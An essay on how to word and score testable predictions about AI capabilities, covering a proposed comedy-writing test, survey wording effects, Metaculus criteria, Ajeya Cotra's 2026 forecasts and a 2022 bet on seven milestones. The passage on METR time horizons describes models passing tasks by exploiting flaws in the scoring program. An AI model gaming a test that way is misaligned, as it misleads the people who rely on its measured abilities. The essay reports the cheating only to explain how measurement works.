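In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Taylor Lunt (2025) described what he expected to happen instead of the events in *AI 2027*. He predicted that at the end of 2027 AI still won't be able to produce novel funny jokes, clever prose, great business ideas, new in-demand products or important scientific breakthroughs, "except by accident". Jokes are the easiest of these to test, because people can judge a joke in seconds.

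Lunt chose jokes because he believes clever ones need deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new and useful connections. He thinks language models have improved only at shallow thinking, which is recall and step-by-step processing. Reasoning models don't change his mind. He compares their written steps to solving a hard problem while somebody wipes your memory every ten seconds and leaves you only the words you have written so far. Several readers answered that he had misunderstood the architecture, since a model can use much of its earlier internal processing as well as the words.

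Readers disagreed about the jokes as well. A co-author of *AI 2027* thought it plausible that AI had already met this standard. Another reader expected it to be relatively easy, depending on what "novel" means. A third pointed out that "by accident" means little for a system that always produces its output partly at random. Some people thought the claim might already be false and others thought it would hold for years, but they may have been imagining different tests.

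"Except by accident" is actually a helpful phrase, because it suggests a rate. Lunt isn't saying that an AI will never write a good joke. He is saying that it can't do so dependably, and dependability is something people can measure by comparing many jokes from an AI with many from people who write jokes for a living. Here is a version of the claim that includes all nine parts:

> At the end of 2027, no AI system on public sale will be able to write new jokes that come close to those of professional comedy writers, as judged by the following test. On 15 December 2027, the side that expects AI to succeed chooses one system on public sale and writes its instructions. A referee accepted by both sides then picks 200 news stories from the previous seven days, and the system writes one joke of at most 60 words about each. It may search the web and make as many drafts as it can in an hour for $20,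 but no person may edit its jokes or choose among them. Forty people who earned money by writing comedy in 2027 each write jokes about five of the stories, with the same length limit, an hour for each joke and no use of AI. They receive $100 for each joke and another $100 if it wins. The referee searches for earlier versions of every joke. A joke loses if its set-up and punchline both match one that someone else had already published, and the referee replaces the pair if both jokes match earlier ones. Five people who bought tickets to live comedy in 2027 read each pair in random order, knowing only that two writers worked on each story. They say whether each joke is funny and which of the two is funnier, and the majority decides. The claim is false if the AI wins at least 80 of the 200 pairs, and true if it wins fewer. It is void if the referee has no result by 31 January 2028, or if fewer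 than 100 of the human jokes are funny to a majority of the judges.

The judges decide what is funny, so a clairvoyant could settle this question just by counting their votes, without knowing anything about humour.

The number of pairs determines how far chance can distort the result. If the AI's long-run win rate is *p*, the standard error of its score over *n* pairs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 200, this is about 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so a system exactly as funny as the professionals would normally score between 43% and 57%.

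The threshold of 80 wins in 200 pairs, or 40%, lies between the win rates the two sides should expect. An AI that is as good as the professionals wins half the pairs in the long run and has only about a 0.2% chance of falling below 80. An AI that is funny mainly by accident might win 30%, and its chance of reaching 80 is also about 0.2%. With 20 pairs and a threshold of eight wins, these chances would be 13% and 23%.

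These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but they aren't quite, because each professional writes five jokes and one having a bad week will lose several pairs. If results for the same writer have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.1), to about 4.2 points, and both risks remain below 1%. With only four writers producing 50 jokes each, the standard error would be about 8.6 points, and the threshold would be little more than one standard error from an even score.

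Both sides will look for ways to dismiss a result they don't like, so it is worth going through their objections before the test:

| Objection | Who would raise it | Wording that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI remembered the joke from its training | Sceptic | The stories are at most a week old, and the referee searches for earlier versions |
| Somebody picked the one good joke out of fifty | Sceptic | No person may edit or choose |
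| The professionals didn't try | Sceptic | A winning joke earns double |
| The judges have no taste | Sceptic | They pay to see comedy, and both sides accept the rule beforehand |
| The judges mark down anything that they know an AI wrote | Those who expect success | Judges know only that there were two writers |
| Somebody chose a weak system or gave it poor instructions | Those who expect success | Their own side chooses the system and writes the instructions |
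| Nobody ran the test, so the sceptic won by default | Those who expect success | The claim is void without a result |
| Both jokes were bad, so winning means nothing | Either side | The claim is void if most of the human jokes aren't funny |

Lunt has already raised the objection about taste. When a reader mentioned clever prose by AI, he replied that he had seen people praise AI poetry that turned out to be trash, and that those people had no taste in poetry. Choosing a panel that both sides will trust is a problem in itself, but the choice has to come before anyone sees the jokes.

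Careful wording can't remove every disagreement, including the one over whose jokes the AI's should be compared with. Most adults would probably lose to professional comedy writers, yet nobody would say that most adults can't tell a joke. AI would have a much better chance against ordinary adults, and *AI 2027*'s co-author may have had something like that comparison in mind. Neither comparison is the correct reading of Lunt's sentence, so the two sides have to pick one or run both.

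Lunt might also object that an AI can win by filling in familiar joke formats. He says himself that funny people have memorised many formats, which helps them joke on the spot. The test allows formats because the professionals use them too. If Lunt thinks some formats need no deep thinking, he can list them beforehand and the referee can exclude them for everyone.

His prediction is about "AI", but his reason for it concerns language models, since he thinks progress will require a different architecture. If a company sold a system with such an architecture in 2027 and it won 90 pairs, the claim above would be false, but the result wouldn't count against his theory. Someone who mainly wants to test the theory should limit the claim to language models and define what counts as a language model.

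### How far wording can move the answer

Even a question about jokes needs this much detail, because in several cases a small difference in wording or scoring changed the answer completely.

In Grace's 2016 survey, published in 2017, the combined forecast put full automation 121 years away when the question was about occupations and 44 years away when it was about tasks. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 77 years later.

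People disagree about the cause. Yudkowsky blames guesswork and the wish to sound respectable. The mention of occupations may also have made people think of unemployment. Another explanation, the order of the questions, has some support in the survey's design. Just before the question about "all occupations", people had to name a job that they expected machines to take over especially late and give a date for it, so they could hardly give an earlier date for all jobs together. People who saw the version about tasks did not have to give such a date first.

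Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast was now 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. Both dates were much closer than before, but the gap was still 69 years, so it wasn't a fluke of the first sample. Repeating the survey can't show which explanation is right unless some people get the question about all occupations first. Until then, writers can show that experts expect automation soon, or that they don't, by choosing which date to quote.

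Scoring rules can have the same effect on a measurement. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person ten hours. It solves 45 honestly, fails 35, and gets a pass on the other 20 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. There are three obvious ways to calculate its success rate:

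| Treatment of the 20 cheated runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 45% |
| Leave them out | 56% |
| Count them as successes | 65% |

The model's 50% time horizon is therefore below ten hours under the first rule and above ten hours under the other two. The choice of rule would decide a bet on whether the horizon will exceed ten hours, and the bettors may never have discussed it. Counting cheating as failure suits a question about what the model can be trusted to do. Excluding runs with cheating treats them as uninformative about the model's skill, which overstates that skill if the model cheats mostly on the tasks that are hardest for it.

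The harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory, can make an even larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view.

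The claim "No AI will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026" was therefore true on one harness and false on the other. The foundation uses the Standard score to compare models, which makes sense because every model then has the same help. The higher score seems more relevant to a limit claim in Carlini's sense, where a system may use any tools as long as no person helps it. Adding "on the Standard harness" or "on any harness that the foundation accepts" would have given the claim a clear answer.

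### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

Precise criteria can also go wrong with age. Metaculus has long asked when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Its written criteria require one system to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges exchange text with a person and a program and try to tell which is which;
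- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

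The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers or report on its progress in the game. A company can't meet this requirement by simply linking four specialised programs.

This question is far more exact than "AGI 2027", and each part was a challenge when Metaculus wrote it. In July 2026 it was still open, and the median forecast of about 1,800 people was August 2028. The SAT part is now difficult mainly because of the limit on training data, not the mathematics. Developers train their models on much of the web, which holds many old exams, and they seldom list what they used. A model could therefore far exceed the required score and nobody outside the company could confirm that it qualified.

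The other parts have similar problems. The Loebner contest no longer takes place, so somebody would have to organise a comparable one and persuade Metaculus that it was strict enough. The game seems the clearest part that no general system has publicly demonstrated. Specialised programs mastered it years ago, but with far more than 100 hours of play. A current general model might manage it within the limit, though companies have little commercial reason to try. The same system would also have to meet the other three conditions.

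For these reasons the median can move later while AI improves. A forecaster can become more confident that a system has the abilities but less confident that somebody will prove it in the prescribed way. The median can also move later just because time passes. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the question will resolve in 2026, 25% for 2027, 15% for 2028 and 30% for later. The median falls in 2027, because the first two years add up to 55%. If 2026 ends without a resolution, the forecaster divides the remaining probabilities by 0.7, which raises 2027 to 36% and 2028 to 21%. The median then moves to 2028, even though the forecaster has learned only that nobody completed the four tests in 2026.

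A newspaper that reported such a change as "forecasters now expect AGI later" would misstate what they had forecast. Metaculus could have avoided much of the trouble by setting rules for replacing a test that stops running and for handling training data that nobody can inspect. It could also have asked about each of the four tasks separately, so that a missing demonstration of an old video game couldn't hide progress on the other three.

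## Telling "cannot" from "has not been shown to"

We can't tell from the public record whether *Montezuma's Revenge* is still too hard for general AI systems or whether no company has bothered to try it. The two explanations give different reasons to expect a success next year.

One success under fair conditions refutes a claim that an AI system cannot do something, but failures never prove the claim, because somebody might have succeeded with better tools or another attempt. A failure supports the claim more strongly when the attempt was more likely to succeed if the system had the ability.

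Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has some ability. If it does, a casual attempt will reveal it 10% of the time and a serious attempt 80% of the time. One failed casual attempt should lower the observer's estimate only to 47%, whereas one failed serious attempt should lower it to 17%. Five failed casual attempts would lower it to 37% if they were independent, but five people who use the same poor prompt will probably fail for the same reason.

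### How much effort changes the result

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a system to show what it can do, including the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget they give it. Its effect can be larger than the difference between two generations of models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests, reports scores on a benchmark of 100 specialised chart types. Opus 5 scored 29.6% when it could only look at the image and think, and 83.0% when it could also crop the image and run programs. The older Opus 4.8 scored 75.0% with the same tools, far above Opus 5's score without them.

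Some failures come from the testing software. Anthropic found that its test harness had been cutting off PDFs of more than 100 pages, and scores rose significantly after it fixed the fault. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and research tasks, the public leaderboard had counted 11 of Opus 4.8's 324 runs as failures because the harness produced no output.

The number of attempts matters too. On Toolathlon, Opus 5 succeeded in 80.6% of single attempts. Over three attempts, it completed 87.0% of the tasks at least once, but only 73.1% all three times. The 87.0% figure is relevant to claims that AI can never do a task, and the 73.1% figure to claims that it can't do one dependably.

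A system can also fail every attempt in a test and still have a success rate well above zero. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at the 95% confidence level, which is 26% after ten failures, 14% after twenty and 5% after sixty.

Testers often lack the time to test a model fully. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a record score of 30.2% for the model on ARC-AGI-3, but the foundation tested it at only one effort setting because the testing window was short. The result doesn't show what the model would have scored at the maximum setting.

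Successes also need checking, and one should count against a limit claim only after someone who knows the task has inspected it. In March 2026, a staff note published by METR (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had built mostly playable text versions of two card games, *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*. In July, the note's author looked more closely at the *Slay the Spire* version and found moderate problems that might take an experienced player to notice. The author's impression is that AI work often looks good at first and worse the longer one examines it.

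### Three claims that sound alike

"AI can't organise a child's birthday party" could mean any of these:

- No AI system could do it, even if somebody made a reasonable effort to set it up.
- Nobody has publicly shown an AI system doing it.
- People don't use AI to do it in ordinary life.

If no AI system could do a task, nobody will have shown one doing it and nobody will be using AI for it. But the lack of a demonstration or of users doesn't prove that no system could do it. Parents might not use AI to plan parties because they enjoy the planning, don't trust the system with a credit card or have never thought of it. It is a mistake for sceptics to treat the lack of ordinary use as proof of inability, or for enthusiasts to treat one demonstration as proof that ordinary use will soon follow.

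Naam's figures on AI inside OpenAI and Google are evidence about ordinary use, so they matter for predicting how fast AI will change the economy. They are weaker evidence about what the same models could do if someone prepared each task carefully, although the companies' staff have better access to the models than most people and more motive to make them work.

The lack of a demonstration generally supports the claim that an AI system cannot do something when someone had a strong reason to try and the public would have heard about a success.

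### Budgets, attempts and a duty to try

People who want to test the claim of inability have to settle four things in advance. If they leave one open, whatever happens by default will usually help one side:

| Left open | Default that favours the sceptic | Default that favours those who expect success |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Whatever a casual tester happens to spend | No limit, so a success at any price counts |
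| Attempts | One | Unlimited, and only the best one counts |
| Who must try | The sceptic, who has no reason to try hard | The other side, with nobody watching |
| What happens if nobody tries | The claim stands | The claim fails |

A reasonable compromise is to fix the budget and the number of attempts, and to have the side that expects success run the trial in front of a referee. That side has the motive to find good tools and prompts. If it has the money and access but declines to run the trial, the claim that the system cannot do the task can fairly stand.

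Declaring the claim void when nobody tries, as in the test about jokes, rewards whichever side expects to lose if that side can prevent the trial, even though the rule looks neutral. The parties can instead ask judges whether a success would have been feasible, as Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage allowed for in their bet. This avoids the cost of a trial but favours whichever side the judges already agree with.

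### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined METR, published predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. They included five pairs of tasks, and she thought AI couldn't yet do any of the ten. In each pair, she gave the easier task about an 80% chance of becoming possible by the deadline and the harder one about 20%, so she expected AI to become able to do about four of the five easier tasks and about one of the five harder ones.

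She went back to them in August in another post on Planned Obsolescence (2026). Here are the tasks, with her verdicts as of 13 August:

| Area | Task | Chance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon or a similarly difficult video game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Game play | Win *Slay the Spire 2*, a new card game, about as often as a top player | 20% | Not done |
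| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Logistics | Organise a typical wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from done |
| Video | Make a four-minute video with two characters, a fairly coherent plot and no glaring visual faults | 80% | Not yet, but on track |
| Video | Make a film of over ten minutes that she couldn't easily tell from a film-festival entry | 20% | Not yet, but possible by the deadline |
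| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel (a simple story game) as good as the trashiest ones that people buy | 80% | Probably done |
| Game design | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a visual novel clearly better than *Long Live the Queen* | 20% | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
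| Mathematics | Write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | 20% | Ambiguous |

For the videos and games, the AI had to work from a single paragraph of instructions.

In doubtful cases, Cotra allowed the AI to spend about as much on computing as a person would be paid for the same task. This works well for the wedding, because wedding planners charge fees, but it is less helpful for Pokémon, because ten-year-olds aren't paid to play it. She didn't expect the exact amount to matter much, because she thought AI usually either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it far more cheaply than a person.

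She also expected that some of the tasks would be hard to test with budgets that large, so for those she planned to rely on friends who understand current AI well. Her forecasts are therefore about what AI could do, and a task can count as done without a public demonstration. The weakness is that a forecaster with different friends might reach different verdicts.

The same January post contains numerical forecasts. Her median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, up from $30.5 billion a year earlier. Her median for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, was 169, up from 154. She expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and optimists about AI to outnumber pessimists by four percentage points. Her record for 2025 was mixed. She had overestimated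 progress on nearly every benchmark and underestimated revenue, predicting only about $17 billion.

She gave much lower chances to four extreme outcomes:

- **Nearly full automation of AI research, 10%.** The leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%.
- **AI better than the top human expert in every field, 5%.**
- **AI that could survive and multiply if all humans died, 2.5%.**
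- **A permanent loss of control over some population of AI systems, 0.5%.**

### The correction in March

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours. The record was then 4 hours and 49 minutes, held by Claude Opus 4.5, so she was predicting a fivefold increase. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In a March post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), less than two months after making the forecast, Cotra wrote that it already seemed much too conservative. She now guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

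The evidence for the 12 hours was thin. METR had only 19 tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few hard tasks left, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

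Cotra knew this and didn't rely on the exact figure. She reasoned that models were already solving most of the longest tasks in February, so after ten more months of progress they were unlikely to still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. She also had examples from outside METR's tests, such as AI agents that followed very precise instructions to write a web browser or a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

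She doubted, however, that METR could build new tasks fast enough to measure horizons this long. So a limit claim such as "METR will report no horizon above 50 hours in 2026" could come true because METR ran out of hard tasks. Anyone making such a claim needs to say whether it concerns the models or METR's published figures.

### The August verdicts

Cotra delegated much of the August scoring to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. They were useful for searching, but she had to check their conclusions. Fable's first answer was that AI had already managed the four-minute video, and several companies advertised products that seemed to do it. When Cotra asked for the best specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. Sol also ran on its weaker "Instant" setting for part of the conversation because of a payment problem, so it wasn't always working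 at its full capability.

Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, and Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June after about 50 hours. Cotra had allowed only a generic harness that helped no more than the one in Anthropic's public Claude Plays Pokémon project. Without this condition, her forecast would have been true before she made it, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025 with a harness that gave it more help, according to the LessWrong post *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*.

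The developer of Claude's harness also changed it for Opus 4.7. He added tools to zoom in on the screen and store screenshots, although he had removed some other kinds of help over time. Nobody seems to have rerun the older models with the new harness, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the model. Fable's run mostly avoids this problem because, according to the caption of Anthropic's video *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision*, the model had only raw screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids.

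Fable did have prior knowledge of the game. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze repeated the set-up and read the model's reasoning. Long before the model received an early item, it had written down which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect. Cotra's wording allows this, since it excludes special training for the game but not old walkthroughs in the general training data.

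Cotra compared a child's effort with a model's by computation instead of cost. She estimated that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a leading model uses about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. On those figures, a model could produce 450 million tokens with the computation a child's brain uses in 50 hours. Estimates for the brain are very uncertain, and the comparison leaves out the computation used to train the model.

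She says Opus 4.7 ran for about 112,000 steps over several months. *A year late* gives the same figure for how long the older Opus 4.5 was lost in a single building, so she may have mixed up the two. Even if she did, Fable's run would be enough to support her verdict.

The olympiad result is the clearest of the ten. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* notes that in 2025 no AI system had solved the hardest problem. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. A perfect score includes the hardest problem, whichever one that was. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), the companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human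 help and that the organisers graded the answers.

An investor reported perfect scores for four more models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that he tested these models himself and used AI agents to grade them. Even under a strict standard that excludes all four results, the task could still be considered done.

Cotra thought that AI had every component needed to organise a birthday party, but she couldn't find an example of AI doing so. Fable believed that somebody had probably used AI to do this without documenting it, while Sol thought that AI probably couldn't do it yet. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but called the result unclear, because an agent might manage the party if somebody spent more on set-up and computing than a child's party is worth to them. A trial with a few volunteer families, an observer and a budget equal to a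 party planner's fee could have given a much better answer.

Cotra was far more confident about the wedding than the party. Companies would make money from a system that could plan weddings alone, and she was sure she would have heard about the first such wedding. A parent whose AI ordered a cake has little reason to publicize it, so the lack of reports about parties is weaker evidence. She also expects the agents' poor reliability and judgement to matter more in a project as large as a wedding.

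*Slay the Spire 2* came out in March, and *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (ndwang, 2026) describes one early attempt at it, which used $100 of computing credits and a Friday night. An attempt that small is weak evidence of a limit. Cotra relied on a more serious project, in which AI agents won 6 of 10 games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. Their true win rate at the higher difficulty could still be as high as 13%. But these agents had a harness built for this game, more help than her rule permits, and they still did much worse than she would expect of a top player after 50 hours. She thought more practice would improve their results, though probably not to that level.

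**The visual novels.** Several games on the online shop Steam are advertised as made almost entirely by AI. Cotra suspects that people gave the AI much more than one paragraph of guidance. She still counted the easier task as probably done, because she thinks a good general harness could do it and she had said she would judge what was feasible. The harder task wasn't close to being done.

By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking programs had verified them. Cotra first thought this settled her forecast about a mathematics paper. Several people then told her the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the papers themselves. She decided AI had met the forecast "in spirit", because she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics, but she left the verdict ambiguous.

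The gap between proving and writing seems to have continued into the autumn. Zvi reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in October, using an average of about three hours of computing per question. In late November, he reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof took 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it to 76,000. The same post calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. A proof of that length may be correct but still not be a paper that a journal could print, and it is a poor example of work done "from scratch" because it had a human co-author. If Cotra had asked for "a new result that a top journal would want", AI would have met her forecast easily.

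### Ten forecasts and one score

The Brier score is a common way to grade probability forecasts. For each forecast, take the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the differences and average them:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a task that Cotra gave an 80% chance gets done, it adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if it doesn't, it adds 0.8² = 0.64. The figures are reversed for the 20% tasks, so each forecast adds 0.04 if it was on the right side of 50% and 0.64 if it was on the wrong side.

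The score depends on the birthday party, the visual novel and the mathematics paper. A strict reading counts none of them as done, and a generous reading counts all three. Two mixed readings are also possible:

| Reading, as of August | Forecasts on the right side | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: only Pokémon and the olympiad are done | 7 of 10 | 0.22 |
| Generous: the party, visual novel and paper are done too | 8 of 10 | 0.16 |
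| The party and visual novel are done, but not the paper | 9 of 10 | 0.10 |
| The paper is done, but not the party or visual novel | 6 of 10 | 0.28 |

If Cotra's probabilities were exactly right, she should expect a score of 0.16. Depending on how the three unclear verdicts are decided, her score can range from much better than that to worse than she would have got by saying 50% every time. The scores are also provisional, because the tasks had four and a half months left. For example, if a good four-minute video appeared by the deadline, her strict score would improve to 0.16.

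Even clear verdicts on ten tasks would be weak evidence of Cotra's skill. If the tasks were independent, a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would still score 0.22 or worse about 32% of the time. An overconfident forecaster, whose "80%" events happen only 60% of the time and whose "20%" events happen 40% of the time, would score 0.16 or better about 17% of the time. The tasks also aren't independent, because a system that can make the ten-minute film can almost certainly make the four-minute video. Cotra later thought she had set those two bars too close together.

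A Brier score is more informative when two people forecast the same events. A sceptic who gave each of the easier tasks 50% and each of the harder ones 5% would score 0.13 on the strict reading, beating Cotra's 0.22, but 0.22 on the generous reading, losing to her 0.16. Which of them seems to have had the better view of AI progress would therefore depend on whether an undocumented party or a badly written proof counts.

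Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. At that pace, the seven months since January had brought about nine to ten and a half months of the progress she expected. This is an overall impression that nobody could calculate from ten verdicts. She judged mathematics to be well ahead of her forecasts, game play and game design a little ahead, and logistics and video roughly on schedule.

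She didn't think this meant she had to raise her probabilities for the extreme outcomes. But according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote in November, after METR's review of Anthropic, that AI seemed to have passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. Passing that threshold is still far from a company being able to dismiss its researchers and barely slow down.

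One reason for her caution in August was that she had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI. Her results fit this explanation, though five areas are too few to establish it. AI did best on olympiad problems and formal proofs, where success has an exact definition and a company can train a model on thousands of similar problems. It was furthest behind on the wedding, where success depends on what a hundred guests and a dozen suppliers want.

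## Whether the test measures the disputed ability

Cotra suspected that the tasks on her list suited AI partly because they were easy to specify. The same doubt applies to most tests that two sides can agree on. Nobody can directly measure mathematical insight or the ability to hold down a job, so the two sides have to use a proxy, a measurable task that stands in for the disputed ability.

A bar exam is a proxy for being able to practise law. It works fairly well for people, because someone who can pass it can nearly always remember what a client said yesterday. AI systems often have one ability without another that would accompany it in people, so a pass is weaker evidence about the abilities the exam doesn't test.

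A proxy can fail in three ways:

- **The task is easier than it looked.** The designers of the Winograd schemas thought nobody could solve them without common sense, and they were wrong.
- **The system trained on the task or its answers.** A student who has seen the exam paper will get a high mark that is poor evidence about the next exam.
- **Success doesn't carry over to real work.** A model could master the simulated vending machine and still run a shop badly.

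These failures are common. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined the ability, chose the tasks and scored the answers, and concluded that these weaknesses undermine claims based on the results.

### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this strongly overstated. Their reply, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones:

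| Milestone | Threshold |
|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | More than 80% in every subject |
| Training compute | One training run of more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or one that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices |
| MATH, competition problems for secondary-school students | More than 90%, with no calculator and no running of code |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | More than 80% of the competition-level problems, with one program for each that passes every check |
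| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal, on problems that were clearly not in the training data |
| Dishwashing robot | Washes dishes, unloads an ordinary dishwasher and stacks a cabinet, with errors in fewer than 1% of full trials and in less than 120% of a person's time |
| Tesla's self-driving | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, including mistakes that a human driver prevented |

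They offered to bet that no more than one of these would happen by 1 January 2026 at even odds, or by 1 January 2030 at 3:1 in their favour. One person took each version.

The resolution criteria were unusually careful. Results on a benchmark didn't count if the test questions had been in the training data. A video of a robot didn't count unless its makers reported how often the robot failed. In a dispute, the bettors would email the lead developer to ask whether the system qualified. Someone with all the facts could have settled most of the seven without asking what they meant. But neither Barnett nor Besiroglu had looked closely at what some of the tests contained.

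### What was in the MATH benchmark

When they made the offer, the best published score on MATH was 6.9%. A few months later Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematics, which scored just over 50%.

Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, including those of its creators, who presented it as a difficult set of competition problems. When he later downloaded it and read the problems himself, he found that many needed only a standard formula, and some were so simple that Wolfram Alpha, a website that does calculations, could solve them. The old record was also misleading. It came from a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, because the researchers hadn't trained anything larger on the problems. Much of the jump from 6.9% to 50% therefore reflected three years of earlier progress that nobody had measured on this test.

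Barnett cut his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, but he moved his median date for AGI by only a few years. He said he had learned mainly that MATH was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

One of the people betting against Barnett thought he should have changed his view more. If GPT-2's successors could have done these problems all along, then Barnett had underestimated the models that existed when he made the bet. He answered that he had already believed they could do simple problems. That may be true, but he also expected them to stay below 90% on a test made largely of such problems. These beliefs are consistent only if he was wrong about the test, which he says he was.

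Models may also have seen the answers to MATH problems in training. In 2024 a reader of the bet pointed to research by the company Consequent AI, which had changed the details of MATH problems and found that models did worse on the altered versions, as one would expect if they had memorised the originals. Another reader objected that the new problems might be harder, since writers of competition problems choose numbers that work out neatly. The company hadn't checked how well people did on its versions.

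The company Scale AI ran a better-controlled comparison for GSM8k, a benchmark of easier word problems. It wrote about a thousand new problems designed to match the old ones in difficulty. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did almost as well on the new set, while those from some other companies did noticeably worse. If MATH had leaked into training data, GSM8k probably had too, so the result suggests that memorization explained little of the best models' scores.

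### The concessions and the final count

By November 2022 Barnett expected to lose, and he published a retrospective on each milestone. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Barnett still doubted that AI had clearly reached any milestone. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, for instance, but he didn't think it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He conceded because he thought any win would probably be on a technicality.

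The table sets his verdict on each milestone beside what had happened by the first deadline:

| Milestone | Barnett's retrospective | On 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | The trend already pointed above 90% within a few years, and guessing alone scores 25% | Doubtful as written |
| Training compute | Compute was doubling every six months, so 3.5 more years would be enough | Too close to call |
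| MATH | About 80% of the problems need no sophisticated insight | Met |
| APPS | Incorrect programs could pass the checks | No clear public result |
| Olympiad | A gold medal was probably easier than he had been told | Met |
| Dishes | Still "fundamentally right" | Not met |
| Tesla | Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime, so the bar wasn't very high | Not met |

The bet would be lost if two milestones were met. In Google's May 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5, a specialised version scored 91.1% on MATH by writing 256 solutions to each problem and picking one, without running code. Models also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad, as Cotra notes in *Hurtling through 2026*.

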